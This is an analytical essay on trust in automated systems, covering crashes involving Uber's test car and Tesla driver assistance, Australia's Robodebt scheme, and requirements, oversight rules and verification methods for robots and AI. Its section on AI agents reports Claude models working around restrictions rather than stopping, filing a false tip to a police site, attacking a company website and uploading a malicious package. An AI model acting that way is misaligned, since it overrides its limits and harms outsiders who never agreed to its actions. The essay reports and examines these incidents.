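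Investigators could not determine what the pedestrian believed. She may not have seen the car, or may have misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which can severely impair perception and judgment. She was crossing where signs prohibited it, although a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path. If she expected the car to brake, she was depending on a system and an operator she knew nothing about.

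The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, and American law prohibits using its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. It can therefore describe how several failures combined without deciding how much each party should pay.

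### The Benavides verdict

A jury in a damages case has to divide responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot driver assistance through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. According to Carrier Management (2026), he was bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had a reactive role and the couple a passive one.

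McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. This is unusually direct evidence of overtrust, but he testified years after the crash and had a reason to emphasise the car's part in it. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* notes, but his reputation was still at stake. The IIHS survey of owners is better evidence of how many drivers might share his belief.

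In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, Parameter reports. The jury awarded about $243 million: $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

The 33% is a share of legal responsibility. It does not mean that Tesla's statements caused a third of McGee's trust, or that the car was a third less trustworthy than it should have been. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, blamed Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system" and accused the company of misrepresenting what Autopilot could do, according to CBT News. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, this amounts to accusing Tesla of encouraging unwarranted trust. Establishing that about McGee requires showing that the company exaggerated, that he believed the exaggeration, and that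 he drove differently because of it.

Tesla maintained that the car had no design defect and that the company was not legally liable for a driver's error. It argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking. According to Electrek (2026), it also complained that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Both sides had a reason to simplify, because the plaintiffs needed to attribute McGee's trust largely to Tesla and Tesla needed to attribute his behaviour to him.

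A trial can also bring out evidence that would otherwise stay private. Electrek, which has long criticised Tesla's marketing, argues that the case matters because jurors saw internal company evidence and could compare the marketing with what the system did. They would not have weighed that evidence if Tesla had accepted an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Which cases reach a verdict therefore depends partly on what the parties will pay to avoid a trial.

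Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The coalition objects to the size of the punitive damages and to what it sees as a new legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

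### The crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman who was standing in her front room. The driver said that driver assistance had been engaged, and the sheriff's office repeated this in a statement. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that, within days, the head of Tesla's self-driving programme replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. At that stage the public had only these two accounts, from parties who each had an interest in blaming the other.

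The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report published in July, largely supports Tesla's account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision. Data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator fully. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street when it crashed.

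Both early accounts were therefore partly true. The system was engaged, but the driver was controlling the speed with his foot. If investigators had relied on his statement alone, the crash could have been recorded as a case of a driver trusting his car too much.

Investigators, however, found searches on the driver's phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Someone who finds a system too cautious may override it because he trusts his own driving more. But the driver also told police that he had passed out, and a record of the pedal's position does not show whether he meant to press it. He faces a manslaughter charge, and the woman's family is suing both him and Tesla, so his account and the company's both have legal consequences.

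Some news reports went further than the evidence. Before the NTSB had determined a probable cause, The Next Web wrote that the agency had found the driver to be the cause and that this cleared Tesla's software. In a preliminary report on another fatal Tesla crash in Texas, the NTSB (2021) warned that "no conclusions about the cause of the crash should be drawn" from it.

By Tesla's account, the drivers in both the Katy and Key Largo crashes overrode the automation with the accelerator. An override lets a driver correct the car when it is wrong, but it also lets a mistaken or reckless driver cancel the car's protection. Whether a car should obey a fully pressed accelerator on a street that ends in a row of houses is a question about the car's trustworthiness, and evidence that the driver pressed the pedal does not settle it. The woman in the house had only a passive role. She had no part in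 any of these choices and had probably never noticed the car.

### Regulators and redacted records

The NTSB found that drivers' inattention and overreliance on Tesla's Autopilot were among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, looks mainly for defects in vehicles, Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars was meant to improve how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive.

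NHTSA's more recent investigations concern what the car itself can do. In March 2026, it upgraded an inquiry covering 3.2 million Teslas after crashes in which Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agency is also examining 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology. NHTSA could find that the system is less trustworthy than drivers have been led to expect, but these inquiries are still open.

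In the past decade, the agency has opened 46 special investigations of crashes that may have involved Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving technology, including the one in Katy. More than a dozen of these crashes were fatal. The number of investigations depends partly on which crashes attract the agency's attention. Dividing it by the number of Teslas on the road would not give a rate of overtrust, because most drivers who overtrust their cars don't crash on any given trip, and some drivers who crash did not overtrust their cars.

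Even a confirmed record that the system was engaged may reveal little about a crash. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, killing both Tesla drivers. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which confirm that driver assistance was engaged. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports that Tesla had blacked out the account of each crash, the software version, and the field on whether the car was within its intended operating area. Tesla classed this material as confidential business information.

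Without it, outsiders can't tell why the cars stopped. The software might have reacted to an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a machine failure. Or it might have stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding, in which case the car may have done what its designers intended and still left the driver in serious danger. How much other drivers should trust the system depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

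In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on additional redacted federal records. Secrecy also affects approvals. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and, at Tesla's request, kept its safety review confidential. A driver who learns of the approval has what Schlicker and colleagues call a secondary cue, but can't examine the evidence behind it.

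### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme put hundreds of thousands of people in a passive role. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated calculation to recover what it believed were overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel witnesses to testify and departments to produce documents. Its *Report* (2023) describes the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

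The calculation was far simpler than the software in a driverless car. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight because their entitlement depended on what they earned in it. The tax office held income totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme compared the two and, if the person did not explain a difference, spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights. It then treated any benefit paid above the resulting entitlement as a debt.

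Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She earns A$20,800 in total, an average of A$800 over 26 fortnights. Like Anna's expectation of her car, that average is right overall but wrong in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$800 is entitled to only A$150. Calculating her benefit from the average would therefore produce a debt of A$350 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, or A$4,550 in total, although she owes nothing.

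The officials and ministers who designed the scheme had a proactive role. Government staff had previously done more to check such differences, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. This was formally a reactive role, since people could respond and correct the figures. But some never received the letter, did not understand what they had to do, or could no longer get the payslips, so their role was passive in practice. When they did not respond, the scheme used the average.

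Some of those responsible may have overtrusted the calculation, but others relied on it after being told that it was unsound. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal sent to cabinet the next year nevertheless gave the impression that no new legislation was necessary. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

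Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which assumes that the person who decides to depend on something is also the one who could lose by it. Under Robodebt, officials were willing to depend on the calculation but had little to lose from its errors, while the people it billed had a great deal to lose and had not chosen to depend on it. A survey of trust would have had to cover both groups to include the people at risk and those whose trust determined what happened. The same division exists in the care home and the bank, although there a nurse or loan officer deals with some of the people affected.

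This division is dangerous because a decision-maker who loses nothing from a failure can accept any chance of success, however small. Robodebt's incentives were worse, because false debts counted as money recovered when people paid them, so the government could mistake some of the system's failures for successes.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. An inquiry can count the people affected here, unlike inattentive drivers, because the same rule produced every claim and the government kept records of them. That count doesn't measure how many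 officials believed in the method.

The commission relied less on hindsight than many inquiries do, because it had written warnings from before the scheme began. Its setting was still political, since a Labor government established it after defeating the conservative coalition whose ministers had run Robodebt. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to the cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He rejected that finding, but the evidence from the legal advice and the arithmetic does not depend on which account of his conduct is right.

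### AI agents on other people's websites

People affected by an AI agent's actions may not know that it has acted. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes how its Claude models acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

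In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little direct harm. A more plausible one could have taken detectives' time or raised the hopes of a victim's family.

Anthropic's staff had a proactive role in setting the models' tasks, while the police had a passive one. Police who invite tips from the public must expect false ones, but they would normally assume that a person had sent them. The police could discard this tip, but they could not trace it to a test or prevent the next one. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

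In an earlier group of incidents, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model attacked a real company's website in four test runs and another uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The testers had mistakenly trusted the model's isolation from the internet, which they had reason to think would hold however the model behaved. The company and the repository's users had to depend on that isolation without knowing it existed.

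Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records, so it could also count the transcripts in which it found nothing similar. Crash investigations usually lack such a count. But dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would not give the risk to outsiders, because many of those transcripts may come from tasks in which the model had no internet access, and a search can miss actions that nobody thought to look for.

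Anthropic also investigated itself and described the effects of the actions in its October report as minimal. The treatment of the police tip supports that description in one case. But Anthropic chose which records to search and what to publish, and outsiders can judge only the effects that reached them. The company notified the parties affected by the earlier incidents. After the later ones, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a safeguard the police in Philadelphia could not have imposed.

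## Writing requirements for trustworthiness and for users' trust

Several of the failures in these investigations began with a missing requirement. Uber's engineers did not require their software to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk, and Robodebt's designers did not require the government to prove the debts it claimed. Engineers can verify a system only against its written requirements, so a mistake at this stage can pass every later check.

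### Why trustworthiness is hard to specify

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) describes ten open problems that researchers in a British programme on autonomous systems identified at a 2021 workshop. Several of these problems arise because most rules were written for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. Under the UK Highway Code, for example, overtaking drivers should return to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Learner drivers spend much of their training on such special cases. An engineer has to define "cutting in" as a distance or a time, and the right figure depends on the speed, the weather and the other driver.

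Open environments also force engineers to make assumptions. In one example, a specification required a warehouse robot never to hit a wall. Software that builds controllers from specifications reported that no robot could meet this requirement, because the specification didn't include the assumption that walls stay still, and a moving wall could hit the robot. Adding that assumption solved the problem. But some assumptions that make a specification easier to meet are false, such as the assumption that people cross roads only at crosswalks.

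Developers of systems that learn from data often specify the task through examples, such as images that radiologists have already diagnosed. But a system can match the radiologists' diagnoses for the wrong reasons. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research on AI that detected COVID-19 in X-rays by using irrelevant features of the images. Such a system could still meet a requirement to agree with radiologists on 95% of test images. If a system keeps learning in use, its behaviour may also change after testing. Existing aviation standards assume that engineers can define the requirements completely before an aircraft enters service.

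Requirements can also conflict. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine a driverless car in a market square where pedestrians wander across the road. The safest choice is to wait until the way is clear, but that might take all day. Creeping forward gets the passengers home but puts the pedestrians at slightly greater risk. The passengers and the pedestrians could reasonably want different limits on that risk.

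Autili and colleagues add that people's values differ and change, and that most people find it hard to state their ethical views precisely. They suggest starting with a default profile, letting users adjust it, and then refining it based on their behaviour. They warn that a system will act on its description of a person even when the description is wrong. Designers also can't settle every trade-off in advance, because they don't know who will be present. They therefore propose that systems negotiate while in use, guiding the people involved to relax some of their requirements until everyone's requirements are met to some degree.

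Negotiation would suit passengers who disagree about how fast their hired car should take corners, but not a cyclist beside the car, who has no way to take part. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) distinguish hard ethics, which consists of fixed constraints such as safety, from soft ethics, which covers values that people may trade against each other in context. The cyclist's safety would fall under hard ethics and the passengers' comfort under soft ethics. But Silva Junior and colleagues class privacy and fairness as soft, and a loan applicant might not want a bank to treat fairness as negotiable.

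### From a principle to a rule

One method for turning such values into requirements is called SLEEC, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate it with a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The method has four main steps:

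1. Choose a principle, such as respect for the user's autonomy.
2. Find a proxy, something more concrete that can stand for the principle. Here it is the user's assent.
3. Connect the proxy to a capability of the robot, such as recognising a spoken yes or no.
4. Write a rule of the form "when this happens, then do that", with exceptions that begin with "unless".

Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users are meant to write the requirements together. If the group can't agree on rules the robot can follow, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project and consider that a good outcome.

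A much-used example concerns a care robot and a set of curtains. In plain words, the rule is:

- When the user asks for open curtains, the robot opens them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

The first line respects the user's autonomy, the second protects their dignity, and the third puts relief from distress above dignity. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) shows that the word "unless" causes logical trouble. Earlier versions of the method treated it as "or". Let p mean that the robot opens the curtains, q that the user is undressed, and r that the user is highly distressed. The rule could then become either of two formulas:

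p ∨ q ∨ r

(p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r)

The first formula lets the robot leave the curtains closed if the user is undressed or distressed, and the second only if the user is both. The last line was meant to make the robot open the curtains for someone who is undressed and distressed, but neither formula requires this.

The solution is to read the exceptions in order. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the last exception that applies takes priority over the others. This gives one answer for every case:

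| | Not highly distressed | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains | Opens the curtains |
| Undressed | Leaves them closed and explains | Opens the curtains |

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives such rules a precise logical form, so that standard reasoning software can work with them.

A precise rule still depends on what the robot can detect. To follow this one, it must recognise whether someone is undressed, which probably requires a camera in the bedroom. A rule meant to protect the user's dignity could therefore reduce their privacy. Somebody also has to decide what level of distress counts as high.

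### Finding conflicts between rules

Rules that look sensible separately can be impossible to follow together. Two of the rules for the home robot are, in plain words:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute, but the second forbids any call before the fourth. People can spot a conflict between two rules by reading them, but 100 rules contain 4,950 pairs. Calinescu and colleagues describe software that finds such conflicts automatically. It translates the rules into a mathematical model of events and passing time, and a program called a model checker searches for a sequence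 of events in which the robot can't obey both rules.

A second program, which examines all the rules together, found a worse problem. The rule requiring the user's assent would stop the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious and can't give it. Calinescu and colleagues changed the rule so that the ban on calling applies only if the user is responsive and lasts one minute instead of four.

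With these changes the robot can obey both rules, but they have side effects that a search for conflicts wouldn't reveal. If the smoke alarm sounds just after the user refuses help, the revised rule still forbids a call for the rest of the minute. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they build the robot to deal with this. The shorter ban also weakens the user's refusal, because the rule lets the robot call anyway after one minute. A specific exception for fire would have removed the conflict without weakening the refusal. Choosing between these repairs is a matter of validation, since it depends on what the user wants.

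Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a version of the second program for people without technical training. It looks for five kinds of fault:

- a rule that the robot can never follow without breaking another;
- a rule that conflicts with another only in some situations;
- a redundant rule, which adds nothing to the rest;
- rules so restrictive that they prevent something the system is meant to do;
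- rules that still allow something harmful.

In a preliminary study, eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and a philosopher, wrote 233 rules for several systems, and the program helped them find 40 faults, or about one for every six rules. This suggests that careful experts often write rules that don't work together. Four practitioners later resolved faults faster with an improved version of the program, although Kolyakov and colleagues attribute part of the gain to its autocomplete. Neither study tested whether robots that followed the corrected rules treated anyone better.

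Silva Junior and colleagues found a conflict of the second kind in a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. A patient may withdraw consent to full monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors. The new consent rule forbids the tracking, but an existing rule requires the system to continue it, so the software gets stuck. The program can identify the two rules and the values behind them, but people have to decide which rule should take priority.

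A program that searches for harmful behaviour also depends on people, who must first list the harms it should look for. If nobody at Uber had listed a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, such a program would not have added that case.

### Requirements for each role

Most of these rules concern what a system does. Requirements can also cover what people understand and can do, and those requirements differ by role. The figures in the table are illustrations, and a real project would need evidence to set them.

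| Role | What can go wrong | A requirement that engineers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive: a worker teaching a cobot | The cobot learns a different rule from the one the worker meant. | Before a new task runs, the cobot shows what it would do in a changed situation and waits for approval. In trials, 95% of workers notice when it has learned the wrong rule. |
| Reactive: a nurse answering alerts | Alerts come too often to take seriously, or too late to act on. | A nurse receives at most two false alerts an hour, and the robot reports at least 98% of falls within 30 seconds. |
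| Passive: a loan applicant | A wrong figure leads to a refusal that nobody reviews. | The bank discloses the software's part in the decision and the main reasons for it. A person with authority to change the decision reviews any challenge within 14 days. |

When a proactive user gives an instruction, the robot has to show her a case in which the instruction's possible meanings differ. If a caregiver says "visit rooms 3 and 4", for example, the robot could ask whether it should visit once or throughout the night. If it just displayed the same words, she would learn only that it heard her. Likewise, a cobot could show the worker where its gripper would close if someone moved the tray.

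For reactive users, the requirements must limit both false alerts and missed falls. Engineers can easily reduce false alerts by making the robot less sensitive, but it will then miss more falls. A limit on false alerts alone would give engineers a reason to do this.

A limit on how late a warning can come may show that a design won't work. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and can recognise a parked lorry 150 metres ahead, five seconds before reaching it. If a distracted driver needs eight seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake, no warning can come early enough. The designers must then make the car brake by itself, improve its sensors, lower its speed or keep the driver watching the road throughout.

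Passive people need notice that a system has affected them, an explanation, and a way to contest the result. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the European Union's law on AI, says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether the system treated a job applicant or benefit claimant unfairly. An explanation is useful if it helps people find mistakes. Engineers could test this by giving volunteers decisions based on files that contain a wrong income and counting how many notice the error.

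As Robodebt showed, a right to contest is useless to people who never receive the letter or can't get the evidence they need. A stronger requirement would make the agency confirm that the person had received the notice, take on the burden of proving the debt, and collect nothing while a challenge was open. These protections wouldn't help a pedestrian, who can't contest a car's decision in the second before it arrives. Requirements that protect pedestrians therefore have to cover how the car behaves, whatever the pedestrian believes about it.

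Disclosure also has little effect if nobody has to act on it. Apple's privacy labels did little to change developers' behaviour, but the permission prompts that followed changed it more. For a requirements engineer, the difference is that a prompt makes the system's behaviour depend on the user's answer, whereas a label only describes that behaviour.

People can also tire of answering prompts. An app asks about tracking once, but a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands among the later requests. A requirement to ask permission should therefore cover only the decisions that matter most to the person.

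### Overtrust as a foreseeable hazard

If designers can predict that people will rely on a machine too much, they can treat this as a hazard like any other. The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does so for cars. It covers dangers that arise when no part is broken, such as when a sensor can't recognise an unusual object. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not "feature abuse", its term for deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use.

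A driver who picks up a phone while the car steers is misusing the car by mistake if he thinks it will watch the road for him. If he knows that it won't, a manufacturer could call his behaviour abuse. But IIHS found that ordinary volunteers became more distracted within weeks, so manufacturers can foresee the behaviour whatever the reason for it. Designers can conclude that the car should respond when a driver stops looking at the road, without knowing what each driver believes.

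UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, applies this reasoning to driver assistance. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, escalate its warnings if the driver seems disengaged, and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. The steering-wheel sensor in the IIHS study of Tesla drivers would not meet the gaze requirement. The regulation applies in the European Union and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States, which belongs to a different international agreement on vehicle rules.

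Regulation also restricts how manufacturers describe these systems to customers, since a misleading name can lead customers to overtrust a system before they have driven the car. Since 2023, California has prohibited carmakers from naming or advertising partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to reserve certain words for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving.

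Rules about wording are hard to verify by reading advertisements, because what matters is what buyers conclude from them. A manufacturer could show an advertisement to people who have never used the system and ask whether the driver must keep watching the road. If one in five said no, the advertisement would fail, even if its small print were accurate.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's law makes automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, an explicit concern of design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's article on human oversight, includes the amendments of 2026. The article covers high-risk systems, and it applies to reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Providers must supply a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

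- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it operates;
- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

These are duties to people in a reactive role. The awareness duty is the weakest, because a provider could arguably meet it with a warning on a training slide. In Puppart and Aru's study, reading about ChatGPT's weaknesses did not make students significantly less likely to accept its wrong answers.

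A requirement about results would be easier to check and more useful. For example, a bank could include some recommendations it knows are wrong among those its loan officers receive, and require the officers to reject at least 80% of the wrong recommendations and no more than 5% of the correct ones. Without the 5% limit, officers could pass by rejecting every recommendation.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks let fewer errors through. If each person independently misses 30% of false matches, only 9% get past both, but the figure remains 30% if the second person sees the first's approval and simply agrees. The article allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two checks are disproportionate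 under the law.

In December 2026, providers do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Most of the Act's other provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

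Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan is a high-risk use, so the Act's requirements for such uses will not cover the loan officer and the applicant in the earlier examples until December 2027. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency duties were not postponed in the same way and have applied since August. The rules for cars are mostly in separate vehicle legislation.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that changed the dates, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Until the others appear, companies have little official guidance on how well a human overseer must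 perform.

The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, so they can comply even if their staff still lack it. Lawmakers made the change mainly to reduce the burden on smaller companies.

### Engineering for trust or for trustworthiness

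Engineers disagree about whether users' trust should be a requirement. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner and colleagues (2021) argue that engineers should primarily aim for trustworthiness. Developers often add explanations to gain users' trust, but psychological studies show that explanations don't reliably do so. Kästner and colleagues still want explanations because they can make a system more trustworthy even when they don't lead anyone to trust it. Máté and colleagues agree that nobody can build trust into a system, because trust depends on the system's users.

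Teams also have a moral reason to be wary of using trust as a target. A team that has to raise users' average trust rating from 5 to 6 can improve the product or give it a friendlier voice, and the second is usually easier. Srinivasan and Thomason's misleading "AI is thinking..." message is a mild example of this temptation.

Autili and colleagues, by contrast, call for methods that enable trust. A sound system does no good if people refuse to use it, as the paper mills found when their operators rejected automatic controllers. Abeywickrama and colleagues similarly argue that a system must be both safe and seen to be safe. They even suggest that a loss of trust might require engineers to change how a system behaves when it already operates safely. A car that passes cyclists at a safe but frightening distance might be an example. Leaving more room would be reasonable, because fear is itself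 a harm and a frightened cyclist may swerve.

Kästner and colleagues accept that trust matters, and Autili and colleagues want confidence to rest partly on measured quality, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They differ mainly over what engineers should do when people don't trust a trustworthy system. Engineers could give people better evidence, which Máté and colleagues call assessability and count as part of trustworthiness. Or they could make the system more reassuring, but that would work equally well to raise trust in a bad system.

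Engineers could turn Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust into a requirement that both sides might accept. They could require that, after a reasonable period of use, users trust a version with a known fault less than the normal one, rather than setting a minimum level of trust. A friendly voice would not help a product pass, because it would raise trust in both versions. The test would also protect users who trust the system too little, since their trust would have to rise when the system improved.

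### Should a car smile at pedestrians?

Autili and colleagues give a simple example of building trust, in which a car "smiles" on a display to tell pedestrians that they can safely cross. They don't report testing the idea, but it addresses a real difficulty, because pedestrians often look at a driver's face to see whether the driver has noticed them, and they can't do this with a driverless car.

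A smile on a car could mean that the car has detected the pedestrian, that it will stop, or that the road is safe. The car can't guarantee that the road is safe, since another vehicle may be coming in the next lane. If two people are waiting, each may think the smile is for them, although the car may have detected only one. People also smile to show goodwill, which a car doesn't have, so its smile invites a kind of trust that its behaviour can't justify.

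Pedestrians can already see the car slow down, which is a better cue than a smile on a display. The display is useful only if it informs them earlier or more clearly, but that advantage also makes it dangerous. Suppose the smile appears before 1,000 crossings and the car fails to stop in two of them. A pedestrian who waits to see the car slow down will avoid both failures, but one who has learned from hundreds of correct smiles to step out at once may walk in front of a car that doesn't stop.

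Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2022) tested this danger with a different display in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. People crossed a simulated road in front of an automated car that signalled when it would give way. After learning to rely on the signal, some stepped into the road when it wrongly showed that the car would stop. These pedestrians were briefly in a reactive role because they were responding to a message from the car.

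An engineer could reduce the risk by requiring the car to signal only after it has detected the pedestrian and begun to brake, and to keep braking once the signal is on. A plain word or light could serve as this signal as well as a smile. Pedestrians who are blind or looking the other way would still need the car to stop for them without any signal.

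## Proof, testing and operating records

Suppose a car is required to keep braking once it has signalled to a pedestrian. Engineers can try to prove that the software never breaks this rule, test the car on a track or in simulation, or let it drive on real roads and count the failures. Each method provides evidence of trustworthiness only under assumptions about the system, its surroundings and the people who interact with it.

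### Model checking

Model checking, which can find conflicts between SLEEC rules, can also show whether a design meets a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program then examines every state the system can reach and reports any that breaks the requirement.

Consider a robot that hands a cup to a person. Three yes-or-no facts describe the situation: whether the person is gripping the cup, whether the robot's sensor reports a grip, and whether the robot has let go. These give eight possible states. The robot must never let go while the person isn't gripping the cup. In the model, the person can grip or release the cup at any step, the sensor catches up a step later, and the robot can let go whenever the sensor reports a grip. The program finds this sequence:

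1. The person grips the cup.
2. The sensor reports a grip.
3. The person releases the cup.
4. The robot lets go before the sensor catches up, and the cup falls.

This counterexample shows the engineer what to fix. Suppose she changes the design so that the robot takes a fresh reading and lets go in a single step. The program then finds no failure in any reachable state, so the requirement holds in the model however often the person changes their mind. No number of physical trials could establish that. But a real robot takes time to open its hand, and its sensors make mistakes, so the cup could still fall.

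Each yes-or-no fact in a model doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts give more than a billion. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model, and a proof can't reveal a danger they left out of it.

### Combining proof, simulation and physical trials

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used three methods to check a similar task. A humanoid robot called BERT 2 holds out a table leg to a person. The robot lets go only if its sensors confirm that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. Webster and colleagues required 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory.

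| Method | First result | Main error | Result after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | almost 100% | The model left out dropped objects and let the robot repeat a faulty reading until it came out right. | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | The simulated robot dropped the object too often. | 87.8% |
| Physical trials | 88% | | |

The first proof supported the claim that the robot was good enough for a factory, but the trials refuted that claim. More accurate sensor figures didn't help at first, because the model treated each reading as a new chance to succeed, whereas in the trials a sensor fault could spoil the whole handover.

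The final agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because Webster and colleagues used failure rates from the trials to correct the other two. The corrected proof amounts to multiplying the chances that the planning software works, the grip holds, the pressure sensor works and the location sensor works:

0.998 × 0.980 × 0.929 × 0.969 ≈ 0.880

The methods give an average success rate of 87.9%, plus or minus 0.1 points, where the range describes how closely their results agree. Because there were only 100 physical trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 94%. The simulation also exposed a fault that nobody had considered, when the robot's control software crashed in one of the 500 runs.

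Ten volunteers took part in the trials. They started each handover but then mainly responded to the robot. Eight studied or worked in robotics, and all ten practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. Webster and colleagues present the 88% as the success rate for people who know the robot and are trying to succeed. The person in the model likewise never gets bored or distracted.

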